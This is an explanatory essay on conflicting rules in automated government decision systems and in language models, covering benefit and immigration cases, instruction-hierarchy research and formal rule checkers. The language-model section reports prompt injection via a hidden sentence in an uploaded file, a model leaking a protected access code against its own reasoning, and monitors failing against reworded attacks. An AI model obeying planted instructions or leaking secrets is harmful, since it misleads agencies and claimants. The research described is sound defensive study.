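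DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had made 651 recommendations for compensation, worth $936,124.80. Of that, 604 people had received $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. If DEWR applied its test consistently, the conflict between the old rule and the new one changed the outcome, not just the procedure, in roughly two-thirds of these cases.

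The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation or explain it. Anyone who disputed a refusal, or wanted compensation for further losses, had to find records, some more than three years old, to prove the effects of the agencies' mistake. In February 2025, seven months into the pause, Services Australia was still warning job seekers that another failure could lead to cancellation.

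This was made worse because the conflict had originally been resolved without anyone noticing. No official had considered these people's circumstances at the time, so DEWR had no earlier reasoning to review and had to work out what someone might have decided. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), the Secretary accepted all the first report's recommendations and undertook not to resume reductions or cancellations until the process demonstrably complied with the law.

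### Universal Credit and the early payday

Australia's software had not been updated to match its statute. Britain's software for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, followed its regulation correctly, but a court still found the result unlawful.

The program calculates each award for a monthly "assessment period", the first of which starts on the date of the claim. Regulation 54 bases earned income on "the actual amounts received in that period", and most of the figures come from employers through the tax authority.

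Many employers pay wages at the end of the month, or earlier when payday falls on a weekend or bank holiday. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, so each of her monthly assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. In 2018, an employee with those dates could receive one salary on 28 February and another on 29 March, just before Easter. Both fell in one assessment period, leaving none in the next. The software treated this as a month of high earnings followed by a month without work.

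The two months do not balance out, because of the work allowance. Parents and people with limited capability for work can earn a set amount each month before their benefit falls. The program then deducts 63 percent of anything they earn above it. Take Johnson's salary of £472 and the 2018 allowance of £192:

- With one salary in each period, the deduction is 63 percent of £280, or £176.40, twice. The total is £352.80.
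- With both salaries in one period, the deduction is 63 percent of £752, or £473.76. The deduction in the following period is zero, and that period's allowance goes unused.

The claimant loses £120.96, which is 63 percent of one allowance. Someone with these dates would have lost that amount four times in 2018, or about £484 in total. This agrees with Johnson's evidence that she was losing about £500 a year. *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers's note on the case, puts the loss from four such months at £1,168 at 2020 rates, but that figure counts the whole allowance. The lost benefit would be 63 percent of it, or about £736.

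The two instructions were to count wages when they arrive and to let claimants keep an allowance from each month's pay. The order of the program's steps determined which one prevailed. The program added up all the wages in the period and then subtracted one allowance. If it had subtracted an allowance from each monthly salary before adding them, nobody would have lost money, but that required information about which month each salary was for, which the calculation ignored. The tax authority's guidance asked employers who paid early to report the contractual date, which would have solved the problem for some claimants if their employers had followed it.

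Claimants discovered the conflict because their income became erratic. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant, received more than £1,000 in some months and £139 in another, and fell about £1,800 behind on her rent. She and Johnson were among four single mothers who took the government to court in 2018.

The first court to hear the case held that the government had misread regulation 54, because "based on" the amounts received left room for an adjustment when a salary clearly belonged to another period. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Rose disagreed, "with some reluctance" (*Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors*, 2020). She reasoned that Parliament had intended a computer to calculate the awards, and that a computer could not judge which wages related to which month for millions of people with different working patterns. But she and her two colleagues held that the government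 had acted irrationally by not adding an exception for this predictable problem.

On this reading, the program implemented regulation 54 accurately. An auditor who compared the code with that regulation line by line would have approved it. Regulation 54 conflicted with the work allowance elsewhere in the same regulations, and the conflict appeared only on certain dates.

The government argued that a fix would mean rebuilding the calculator for at least £7.35 million, and that correcting a case by hand would take an official an hour and a half. The Court of Appeal was not persuaded. The dates of weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead, and the problem may have affected up to 85,000 claimants. According to guidance from the Department for Work and Pensions (2020), amended regulations came into force on 16 November 2020, less than five months after the judgment. They allow officials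 to move a reported salary to a different assessment period, as a minister explained in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*.

Courts do not always intervene when a benefit calculation gives a perverse result. In another 2020 case, which Meers mentions, the High Court did not consider it irrational that the monthly calculation of housing costs failed to reflect a claimant's full annual rent.

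The department could have found the salary problem while it was designing the system. Slides from a workshop in January 2012 covered the effect of weekends and bank holidays on benefit payments, and gave an estimate that 30 million payments a year would go out up to three days early. There was very little evidence that anyone had considered the same effect on wages. In an email that month, the minister asked officials to establish the impact of "bunching pay days" for claimants in work, which Lady Justice Rose thought might refer to this problem. But no document showed that officials had told him about the effect of early wages, or that he had decided not to address it. Testing the system over a full calendar year with a claimant paid at the end of each month would have revealed the problem. Officials had also told the minister that the system might include thresholds to prompt an investigation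 when earnings changed sharply, but the final design left them out.

### A missing option in American immigration detention

In the Australian and British cases, nobody seems to have intended the result. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its software on purpose.

When ICE arrests someone who is eligible for release, an officer decides whether to detain that person until the immigration hearing. The lawyers who later sued ICE said federal law requires an individual decision, based on whether the person is dangerous or likely to abscond (ACLU, *NYCLU Lawsuit*). Since 2013, officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which uses facts such as family ties, time in the country and criminal history.

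The program could originally recommend four outcomes: release on recognizance (a promise to return), release on bond, referral to a supervisor, or detention without bond. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, as summarised in *Velesaca v. Decker* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York), ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and release on recognizance in mid-2017. Officers could still record that a person had strong family ties and no criminal record, but the program could no longer recommend release, whatever they entered.

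The officer had a legal duty to assess the individual, but the program could never recommend release, whatever the assessment showed, and that missing option settled the conflict. The officer still entered the assessment data, which may have made the process look more individual than it was.

ICE's spokesman confirmed to Reuters in 2018 that the program could no longer recommend release, but said that officers could always override a recommendation to detain, according to The Daily Beast's *Is ICE's 'Risk Tool' Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?*. Overrides made a lawful outcome possible, but the plaintiffs alleged that the New York office treated the recommendations as effectively binding, and that when the program referred a case to a supervisor, the supervisor almost inevitably ordered detention (NYCLU, 2020).

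The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested ICE's records under freedom of information law, and had to sue to get them when ICE refused. The records showed that from 2017 ICE's New York office had almost stopped releasing people before their hearings, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. In 2020 a federal court ordered ICE to set aside its no-release policy and return to individual decisions, according to UCLA COVID Behind Bars' *Velesaca v. Decker*.

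The order concerned the New York office's policy as a whole. ICE had changed the program nationwide, so the case does not show how many people were detained because of the missing option and how many because of local managers. Later events suggest that the managers had a large effect. ICE settled the case in 2022, but in March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025)).

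A reviewer could easily have found the missing option without examining any cases, by listing every recommendation the program could make and comparing the list with the outcomes the statute allows. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviewed the program in 2015 and found it ineffective in determining whom to release, but ICE did not remove the option of release on recognizance until two years later.

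### Do programmers make law?

From September 2004, the Colorado Benefits Management System determined who could receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and other welfare. It issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron used it as an example in her 2008 article *Technological Due Process*. She argued that programmers inevitably alter rules when they code them, and that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the changes.

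In this kind of failure, the legal rule conflicts with the programmer's version of it, and the program applies the programmer's version because it contains no other. If a programmer coded the SNAP income limit but left out the exemption for households with an elderly or disabled member, the program would still give the correct answer for every household without such a member, and for many with one. Staff who checked a few ordinary cases would have no reason to suspect an error.

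Comparing the code with the law line by line works well here, though it would have missed the Universal Credit problem. Records of how the program reached each decision also help. The Living Library notes that some automated systems of the early 2000s kept no audit trail, so nobody could review the law and facts behind their decisions.

Besides coding errors, Citron was concerned that a coded rule can bypass both sets of procedures that American agencies act under. The public can usually take part when an agency makes a general rule, and a person whose case is being decided gets notice and a chance to object. A coded rule applies to everyone, like a regulation, but the public had no part in making it, and the claimant may not know that it exists.

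A hearing does not necessarily correct this, because hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. Courts are also badly placed to order a closer look at the program, because they decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing its costs against its benefits. Deciphering a program is expensive, and the benefit to any one claimant may be a few hundred dollars. Citron argued that this test accounts poorly for benefits that accumulate as each correction prevents many more wrong decisions.

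One reply is that officials have always settled such conflicts with manuals. A caseworker's handbook fills gaps in the statute, few claimants read it, and the legislature does not vote on it. Rigid rules also exist outside software. In the Johnson case, Lord Justice Underhill accepted that a workable benefit system may need rules that ignore some differences between people, and said that this would be true even without computers.

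The Australian case gives this reply some support. DEWR planned to leave both the software and its written guide to social security unchanged, and the Ombudsman found that officials did not consider the new discretion themselves. An office working on paper from the same guide might well have cancelled many of the same payments.

But a caseworker can notice that the manual does not fit the person in front of her, and can ask a supervisor or delay the decision. Australian officials could not do this once they had recorded the failure. ICE officers could but, if the plaintiffs are right, rarely did. *When the law is code* quotes Gene Koo of Harvard's Berkman Center, who wrote in a summary of Citron's article that systems built to support decisions quickly start making them. The reply about manuals is therefore strongest where officials can and do depart from the program.

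Citron's complaint about notice also seems harder to dismiss than her complaint about authority. Manuals often go beyond what the legislature authorised, just as code does. But a claimant's lawyer who obtains a manual can point to the sentence that contradicts the statute, which she can rarely do with code. An agency could meet much of the complaint about notice by publishing its business rules, though somebody with legal authority would still need to approve the choices in them.

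## What do language models do when their instructions conflict?

A language model usually still produces a fluent answer when its instructions conflict. It does not return an error, because nothing in the way it works requires the instructions to be consistent. The model processes the system prompt, the case file and the question as one long text and predicts the answer from it word by word. Each of the conflicting instructions makes a different answer more likely.

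Suppose an agency gave a model both instructions from the late appeal, "apply the 30-day deadline to everyone" and "apply the Act", along with the file of the claimant who was in hospital. The deadline instruction makes the model more likely to write a rejection letter, and the Act makes it more likely to write an acceptance. Which one it writes depends on its training, the wording of the two instructions and their positions in the prompt. A programmer can't look up how the model will settle the conflict, as they could by reading the code of a coded program.

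### Detecting a conflict and reporting it

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on writing tasks with planted contradictions. The researchers wrote 100 simple requests, such as an email asking a software developer for a product demo. GPT-4o then added six kinds of requirements, including length, format and style, along with others that contradicted them. One email, for example, had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators corrected debatable conflicts, such as "150–200 words" against "brief". This produced 864 requests with one conflict each.

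The researchers first asked the models whether each request contained a conflict, and about half of the requests did. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of conflicts that a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 87.3 percent. These are good scores, but a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored about 66 percent, and several of the smaller models did no better than that.

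Conflicts between different kinds of requirement were often harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92.7 percent when both requirements were of the same kind, such as two lengths, and 74.6 percent when they were of different kinds, such as a required phrase and a tone that clashed with it. The late appeal is probably closer to the harder kind, since one instruction is about a deadline and the other is about illness.

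He and colleagues then gave models conflicting requests as ordinary tasks, without asking about conflicts. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them in 97.5 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the conflict most often of the models tested, but still in only 45 percent of cases. This included 36 percent in which it asked the user what to do and 9 percent in which it chose a solution and told the user. Qwen2.5-32B detected nearly every request with three or more conflicts when asked, but usually did not mention them when it wrote the text.

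The likely reason is that the two tests require different outputs. A model asked whether there is a conflict has to answer yes or no, and comparing the requirements helps it answer correctly. When the request is for an email, the most likely continuation is an email. Training on examples of helpful, complete answers may strengthen this tendency. He and colleagues measured the behaviour and not its cause, so this is only a plausible explanation. Whatever the cause, an agency cannot infer from a model's good score on detection that the model will report conflicts while it drafts decisions.

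One remedy is to tell the model to check for conflicts and ask about them. With such a prompt, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96 percent of requests with one conflict, up from 1 percent, but also on 40 percent of requests with no conflict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked on 82 percent and 28 percent of these requests, respectively.

False alarms at this rate would be a serious problem for an agency. If 1 in 100 appeals involved a real conflict, a system with GPT-4o's rates would raise 96 correct alarms and 3,960 false ones for every 10,000 appeals, and officials would soon stop reading the alarms. He and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better, but an agency would need to measure false alarms as well as detections.

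Models were also more likely to follow a conflicting requirement when the researchers placed it after the original one instead of before it. This resembles the legal canon that a later law prevails over an earlier one, except that "later" here means further down the page. An agency that adds a new rule at the bottom of its system prompt could therefore change how the model settles conflicts among the existing rules.

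*ConInstruct* tested models only on conflicts that were present in the request from the start, not on conflicts that depend on the facts of a case, such as the late appeal. Its preferred response is to ask the user, which works only if someone is there to answer. A system that drafts decisions overnight would have to stop and send the case to an official.

### Contradictions in a long case file

An automated legal system may also receive contradictory material in the case file or from its search software. JudgeGPT, for instance, answers from ten retrieved passages of law, which may contradict each other.

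Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, inserted three incompatible statements into Wikipedia text of up to 5,000 words. In one version, they gave three different capitals for an invented country and asked what the capital was. Across ten models, 82.6 percent of the answers gave one name, 14.2 percent gave more than one, and 3.1 percent declined to answer or expressed uncertainty.

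For eight of the models, the researchers could also read the probability assigned to each name. Repetition had a strong effect. Stating a name five times instead of once multiplied the odds that it was the favourite by about 63 for Llama-3.1-8B and roughly doubled them for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Position also had an effect, but its direction varied between models, and some models gave higher probabilities to particular invented names. In a case file, a party's claim may be repeated in the application, a cover letter and two later emails, while the document that disproves it appears once.

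These results leave out the two strongest models in the study, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In a trial with the first 50 documents, both consistently detected the contradiction and typically refused to choose. The researchers then dropped them from the main experiment, partly to save money.

Recent language models can fail to report conflicting information in their input. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested 12 models using collections of news articles that contained two conflicting names. GPT-5.2 gave both names in 0 of 2,400 answers when the text was about 1,000 words long, and in 13 of 2,400 when it was about 25,000 words long.

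The test design partly explains these figures. The question ended by telling the models to answer with only the full name, which left no obvious room for a warning. In a smaller set of tests without that instruction, the models reported contradictions more often but still left the large majority unmentioned. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting, so the models did little or no intermediate work before answering. They cite other research in which top models, told to look for contradictions, found about 60 percent of the planted ones.

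Many administrative systems resemble the restrictive version more than an open conversation. A benefits program may need a date, an amount or the word "eligible" in a fixed field, and a model that fills the field has nowhere to report a conflict. Adding a field for conflicts would take little work, although a model could leave it empty.

In the 2026 experiment, models also tended to choose information in the language of the question, and most ignored information in Russian more often than chance would explain. Language decided the outcome in at most about a tenth of cases. Still, the same effect could occur with an immigration file that contains an English statement and a foreign-language certificate, and an official who saw only the draft would not know that language had influenced it.

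Kurfali (2026) calls this behaviour "conflict blindness" and distinguishes it from hallucination, in which a model's answer has no support in the text. Some passages support a conflict-blind answer, but others contradict it. This distinction matters for tools such as Learned Hand, which compares each sentence of a draft with the cited sources. This can catch an invented rule, but it would miss the conflict if the draft followed one of two contradictory passages and cited only that one.

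### Ranking the sources of instructions

Developers' main remedy is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) traces the idea to researchers who formalised it in 2024, and distinguishes it from ordinary instruction following because it concerns which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. The hierarchy's main purpose is security. If a claimant uploads a medical report containing the hidden sentence "approve this application", the model should treat the sentence as part of the document and keep following the agency's prompt.

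Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, use a typical ranking. The system prompt comes first, followed by the user's message, earlier conversation, and finally the output of tools such as a search engine. They define the instructions that a model should obey, called the active set, roughly as follows:

Active set = all instructions in the text, minus any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one

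To comply, a model must find the relevant instructions, work out which ones apply, and write an answer that obeys them. Kariyappa and Suh examined the written reasoning of three models to see which of these steps had failed. They placed zero to eight harmless exchanges between the system instruction and a conflicting user request. Failures generally became more common as the number of exchanges grew, and for formatting rules, Qwen3.6 increasingly failed to mention the system instruction.

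In other cases the model's reasoning was right but its answer was wrong. One system prompt contained a secret access code and an instruction never to reveal it. When a user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode, the model wrote in its reasoning that the answer must not contain the access code, then included it in the answer. A court or agency should therefore be careful about treating a model's written reasoning as the reasons for its decision, because the decision may not follow from that reasoning.

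A small experiment with Google's Gemma-4-31B shows that a model can detect a conflict between instructions and still not follow the higher-priority one. The system prompt told the model to respond only in English, and the user's last message asked for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7 percent of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. But when the researchers asked it whether the request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it almost always answered correctly at every conversation length.

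Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two monitors, each of which runs the same model again on a narrower task. One checks the input for conflicts while the model prepares its main answer, and the other reviews the finished draft and sends it back if it breaks a higher-ranked instruction. The draft review was more effective, reducing failures on formatting rules by 81 to 99 percent in three models, but it increased the typical response time by 48 percent. An agency that takes weeks to decide an appeal could easily accept that delay.

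The monitors did less well against an attacker who kept rewording the request. When an attack succeeded despite the input monitor, the monitor had almost always raised an alarm, but the main model broke the rule anyway. The monitors are designed to correct the answer, not to report that two instructions conflict. For legal use, an agency would want to save each alarm, because the same conflict will probably recur in other cases.

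### Two rules in the same prompt

The hierarchy cannot resolve the late appeal if both instructions are in the system prompt. Kariyappa and Suh's definition removes an instruction only when a *higher-ranked* one conflicts with it. "Apply the 30-day deadline to everyone" and "apply the Act" have the same rank, so both stay in the active set. On day 41, the model has to obey both, but no answer can satisfy them. A monitor that looks only for violations of higher-ranked instructions would not detect this conflict.

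Moving the Act out of the system prompt can make matters worse. Suppose the system prompt contains only the deadline instruction, and the search software supplies the relevant sections of the Act. Search results are tool output, which has the lowest rank, so the agency's instruction would prevail over the statute, the reverse of their order in law. The agency could give the Act some authority by adding "follow any statute that the search returns" to the system prompt, but then this sentence and the deadline instruction would have equal rank again.

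In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose giving each instruction its own rank. They note that ordinary hierarchies have fewer than five levels and treat all instructions within one type of message as equal. They put a numbered label around each instruction and tell the model in an opening sentence that the lower number takes priority. An agency could label the Act as 1 and its own deadline instruction as 2, so that the Act would take priority when the two conflict on day 41.

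The ManyIH-Bench benchmark tests whether models can follow labels that rank conflicting instructions. It has 853 tasks, with up to 12 ranks in a task. About half are programming problems, and the rest are instructions for AI agents. A programming problem might contain three rules on indentation (two spaces, four spaces or a tab), each with a different rank, and similar conflicts over quotation marks and variable names. The model passes only if its program works and follows the highest-priority rule in every conflict.

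The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.5 percent, but OpenAI had reported more than 99 percent for GPT-5 on tests with only two ranks. Part of the difference is due to the strict scoring. On the programming problems, GPT-5.4 followed all the winning style rules 67.9 percent of the time. These problems had an average of six such rules, so a model that followed each rule about 94 percent of the time, independently of the others, would do about as well. An agency with only two or three ranked rules should expect fewer failures than the overall pass rates suggest, although an error rate of 6 percent per rule would still be too high for deciding claims.

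More worryingly, irrelevant details changed the results. Writing the labels differently lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the programming problems by about eight percentage points. The researchers also changed the numbers by up to three while keeping their order the same. This should have had no effect, but GPT-5.4's result switched between pass and fail on 16.4 percent of the problems.

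Numbered labels also leave the hardest legal work to people. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone has already ranked the instructions, and in their benchmark they assign the ranks at random. An agency would have no reason to rank two instructions until it knew they might conflict, and a lawyer would then have to decide which prevails. A single ranking may not be enough, as with the lawyers' canons.

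### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should handle conflicting instructions, and these rules also apply when the models are used in a legal decision system. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI sets the root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation. Higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. When two instructions at the same level contradict each other, the one in the later message replaces the earlier one. This does not resolve the conflict over the late appeal, because both instructions are in the same message, the system prompt.

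The Model Spec gives no authority to tool output or quoted documents unless a higher instruction grants it. This is sensible protection against hidden commands, but it means a retrieved statute binds the model only if the deployer's prompt makes it binding. When two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. For ordinary ambiguity, OpenAI tells the model to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the disruption of asking a question. A general-purpose assistant can reasonably guess at the tone of an email, but a wrong guess in a benefits case can harm the claimant.

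Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It tells Claude to look for the best overall interpretation when a deployer's instructions are ambiguous or conflict, and to consider what the deployer would most plausibly want. If one instruction is more permissive and the other more cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one.

It is not obvious which decision on the late appeal is "cautious", because rejecting it protects public money and accepting it protects a sick person's right to be heard. The constitution's use of the word probably refers to harmful content, where caution means declining to produce it.

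The constitution also says that Claude should generally tell the user about a conflict in the deployer's instructions only if there is good evidence that the user is supposed to see those instructions, or if another important norm requires it. A company has good reasons to want this in a customer service chat. In a legal decision system, however, it could encourage the model to resolve conflicts without reporting them, particularly if the claimant is the user. An agency can change the default by telling the model to report every conflict to a named official, but would then have to test whether the model does so.

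### Precedent, sympathy and the purpose of a rule

Most of the evidence so far concerns emails, invented capitals and indentation. Only a few experiments have tested how models weigh competing considerations in a legal case. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and precedent either supported or contradicted the lower court's decision.

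Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, with little success. They concluded that it was a formalist, meaning it applied the legal rule and disregarded other considerations.

On these facts, the model's approach was both impartial and legally compliant, since the defendant's likeability was legally irrelevant. If a statute tells the official to consider hardship, a model with a strong habit of following the stated rule might give hardship too little weight, but the experiment did not test this. The unsuccessful prompts suggest that a deployer cannot assume a sentence in the system prompt will overcome such a habit.

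Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), using a dispute about which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 always reached the result the researchers considered legally correct, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so about half the time. Part of that gap may reflect discretion rather than error, because some versions of the case applied a flexible standard under which a judge could defend either result. Both experiments provided a file containing the relevant law, so the model didn't have to find it.

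A model may also have to choose between a rule's literal text and its purpose. An ambulance that drives into a park breaks the text of a ban on vehicles, but probably not its purpose. *Evidence of Conceptual Mastery in the Application of Rules by Large Language Models* (José Luiz Nunes, Guilherme Almeida and Brian Flanagan, 2025) compared people's and models' judgements about such cases. The models' answers followed the human pattern, including in scenarios written after the models' training had ended.

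People who have to wait before answering rely more on a rule's text than people who answer quickly. In their second experiment, the researchers described either a delay or time pressure in the prompt, though this could not change how much time a model had. Gemini Pro and Claude 3 shifted in the same way as people, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did not. So a legally irrelevant sentence, such as "this case is urgent", might change how some models balance text against purpose. Two agencies with identical rules could then get different decisions because their vendors chose different models. Tests of bias and of how easily an advocate can sway a model measure other irrelevant influences.

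### A tool for reviewing contracts

A tool written for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows how vague standing instructions work in practice. ProPublica reported in 2025 that a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote the software to review the VA's contracts with outside suppliers. It labelled contracts "munchable" if it classed them as dispensable. It had no role in deciding veterans' benefit claims.

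A language model had instructions to protect contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag others, including those for services that the department's own staff could provide. The prompts did not properly define these categories, and the model had no information on what the staff could do. A contract to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research could reasonably fit in either category. The model still had to label it, and the label did not show that the instructions supported both answers.

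The tool also gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so the text it analysed could omit a clause explaining the connection to patients. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and it valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. The department said its staff reviewed the results before cancelling anything, and the programmer told ProPublica that nobody should simply run his code and do what it recommended. The reviewers could check a contract's value against the department's records, but they would have needed to read the prompts to find out that the instructions were unclear.

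## Can a formal check of legal rules find contradictions?

A solver can find a contradiction between two legal rules if somebody has translated both into logic without already deciding which one prevails. Unlike a language model's answer, the solver's result does not depend on which rule comes last or how often a document repeats a rule. The solver also checks every combination of facts that the translation allows. The weak point is the translation, which people or language models still have to write.

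### The late appeal as a logic problem

The appeal that arrived on day 41 needs three yes-or-no variables: *late* (the appeal missed the deadline), *ill* (illness caused the delay) and *accept* (the agency accepts the appeal). The two instructions become:

- A: late → not accept
- B: (late and ill) → accept

The arrow means "if … then". A formula with an arrow is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. A timely appeal therefore satisfies both A and B, whatever the agency does with it.

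An engineer might first use the solver to check whether A and B can be true together. The solver finds that they can and returns an appeal on day 20 as an example. This result is correct but not very useful, because it shows only that the instructions are compatible in at least one case. A manual with many conflicts would pass the same check if just one possible claimant were unaffected by all of them.

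The right query asks whether any facts leave the agency with no permitted outcome:

There are values of *late* and *ill* for which (A and B) is false whether *accept* is true or false.

If the agency accepts the appeal, it always satisfies B, but it violates A if the appeal is late. If the agency rejects the appeal, it always satisfies A, but it violates B if the appeal is late because of illness. The rules therefore conflict only when *late* and *ill* are both true.

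| Late? | Ill? | Does accepting obey A and B? | Does rejecting obey A and B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last row is the witness case. The first two rows show a different problem: the formulas let the agency reject an appeal that arrived on time. A human reader assumes that a deadline means timely appeals will be accepted, but the encoder has to write "not late → accept". A second query, for facts that permit more than one outcome, would find this gap. It would also find every case in which the law deliberately grants discretion, so a lawyer would have to sort the results.

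A person can check four combinations by hand, but thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations, and real rules also compare dates and sums of money. Solvers such as Z3, which several of the projects below use, can often answer these queries without trying every combination.

### Base rules and exceptions in Catala

Statutes usually state a general rule first and add exceptions later, sometimes in a different act. Most programming languages have no direct way to express this, so the programmer has to merge the rule and its exceptions into one block of code, which a lawyer may find hard to compare with the statute. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language that keeps the statute's structure. The programmer puts the code for each paragraph directly below the paragraph's text, which provides much of the traceability that Australia's compliance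 system lacked.

A Catala program works out each value, such as a tax rate or the outcome of an appeal, as follows:

1. It evaluates all the exceptions to the base rule.
2. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses that exception's value.
3. If two or more apply, it stops with a conflict error.
4. If none applies and the base rule's own condition holds, it uses the base rule.
5. If none applies and that condition fails, it reports that there is no value.

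Suppose a programmer makes "accept" the base rule for appeals and writes A and B as exceptions to it. On day 20, neither exception applies, and the program accepts the appeal. On day 41, if the claimant forgot, only A applies, and the program rejects it. If the claimant was in hospital, both apply, and the program stops instead of silently choosing between them. Someone then has to deal with the conflict before the claimant can get a decision.

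The error for a missing rule is less dependable. Catala treats a yes-or-no condition as false unless a rule makes it true, as lawyers do when they read statutes. If the programmer had defined acceptance as such a condition and forgotten the rule for timely appeals, the program would have rejected those appeals without reporting an error.

Conflict errors also appear only when the program runs on a case that triggers them. Merigoux and colleagues illustrate this with Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets people who sell their home exclude some of the profit from their taxable income. The limit is $250,000, or $500,000 for married couples who meet certain conditions. If a programmer writes the $500,000 limit without the keyword "exception", Catala still accepts the program. It then works for single people but stops with an error at the first qualifying couple, so an agency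 that hasn't tested such a couple could deploy it without seeing the error.

The best-known result from Catala is an error found in the French state's online family benefits simulator, and the conflict check played no part in finding it. Merigoux and colleagues encoded the 27 articles of the Social Security Code that govern these benefits, along with various executive orders. Their program gave the same results as the simulator on some test cases, but they found a difference when they read the simulator's source code. Under article L755-12, the income cap does not apply to families with one child in overseas territories, but the simulator's code omitted this exemption. Their report led to its being added. They noticed the error by comparing the two programs after working through every article themselves.

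### Generating the cases that break a program

Catala reports a conflict only when it runs on a case that triggers one, so someone has to supply that case. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that does this automatically. The tool uses concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic"). It runs the program on actual inputs and records the conditions that determined its path. It then reverses one of those conditions, uses a solver to find inputs that fit the new set, and runs the program again. It repeats this until no unexplored path remains.

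The example is a simple invented income tax. The rate is 20 percent, but households that earn $10,000 or less pay 10 percent, and households with three or more children pay 15 percent. CUTECat starts with a household that has no income and no children. It records two conditions that this household meets (income of at most $10,000 and fewer than three children) and reverses them in turn, starting with the second.

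| Run | Income | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 0 | 10 percent |
| 2 | $0 | 3 | Conflict between 10 and 15 percent |
| 3 | $10,000.01 | 2 | 20 percent |
| 4 | $10,000.01 | 3 | 15 percent |

Four runs cover every path through the rules, and the second finds a witness case, a household with no income. This case would not show a lawyer why the conflict matters, because the household owes nothing at either rate. A family with three children and an income of $9,000 would be a better example, since it would owe $900 at one rate and $1,350 at the other. The tool selects round sums where possible to make its cases easier to check, but the conflict may still make no difference for a round sum.

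The largest program Goutagny and colleagues tested was a Catala version of French housing benefits, which has 19,655 lines including the legal text. For rented homes, CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases in 6 hours and 37 minutes. The researchers also planted faults in 20 copies of the program by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. The tool found all 20 in about half a second on average, which would be fast enough to run on every draft of an amendment.

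These planted faults were of the kinds the tool looks for, since each left some case with two values or none. A wrong rate, such as 12 percent instead of 10, would produce a normal result. CUTECat would generate a test case for it, but someone would need to know the right answer to notice the mistake.

Goutagny and colleagues found one real conflict in the housing benefits. One rule covers people who share a flat and another covers people who rent a single bedroom, and someone who shares a bedroom with a roommate falls under both. Denis Merigoux had already found this by hand while encoding the benefits. He asked the relevant authorities, who thought the case unlikely and gave no interpretation, so the conflict remained. An agency that has no interpretation could at least send such claims to an official instead of letting a programmer choose which rule applies.

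The tool can count the days between two dates, which is enough for a 30-day deadline, but it cannot fully analyze operations such as adding a month. It checks these only on the dates it happens to run, so it may miss some cases. This is a serious gap for benefits. Britain's Universal Credit problem arose from monthly assessment periods and early paydays, so a tool with this limitation might have missed it.

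CUTECat can also generate households that do not exist. Some of its test cases were in both overseas France and housing zone 3, but as far as the researchers know, all overseas territories are in zone 2. The program contained no rule about this, so the solver did not exclude the combination. Experts have to supply such facts, or they will waste time on conflicts that cannot affect anyone.

### A known conflict in the US tax code

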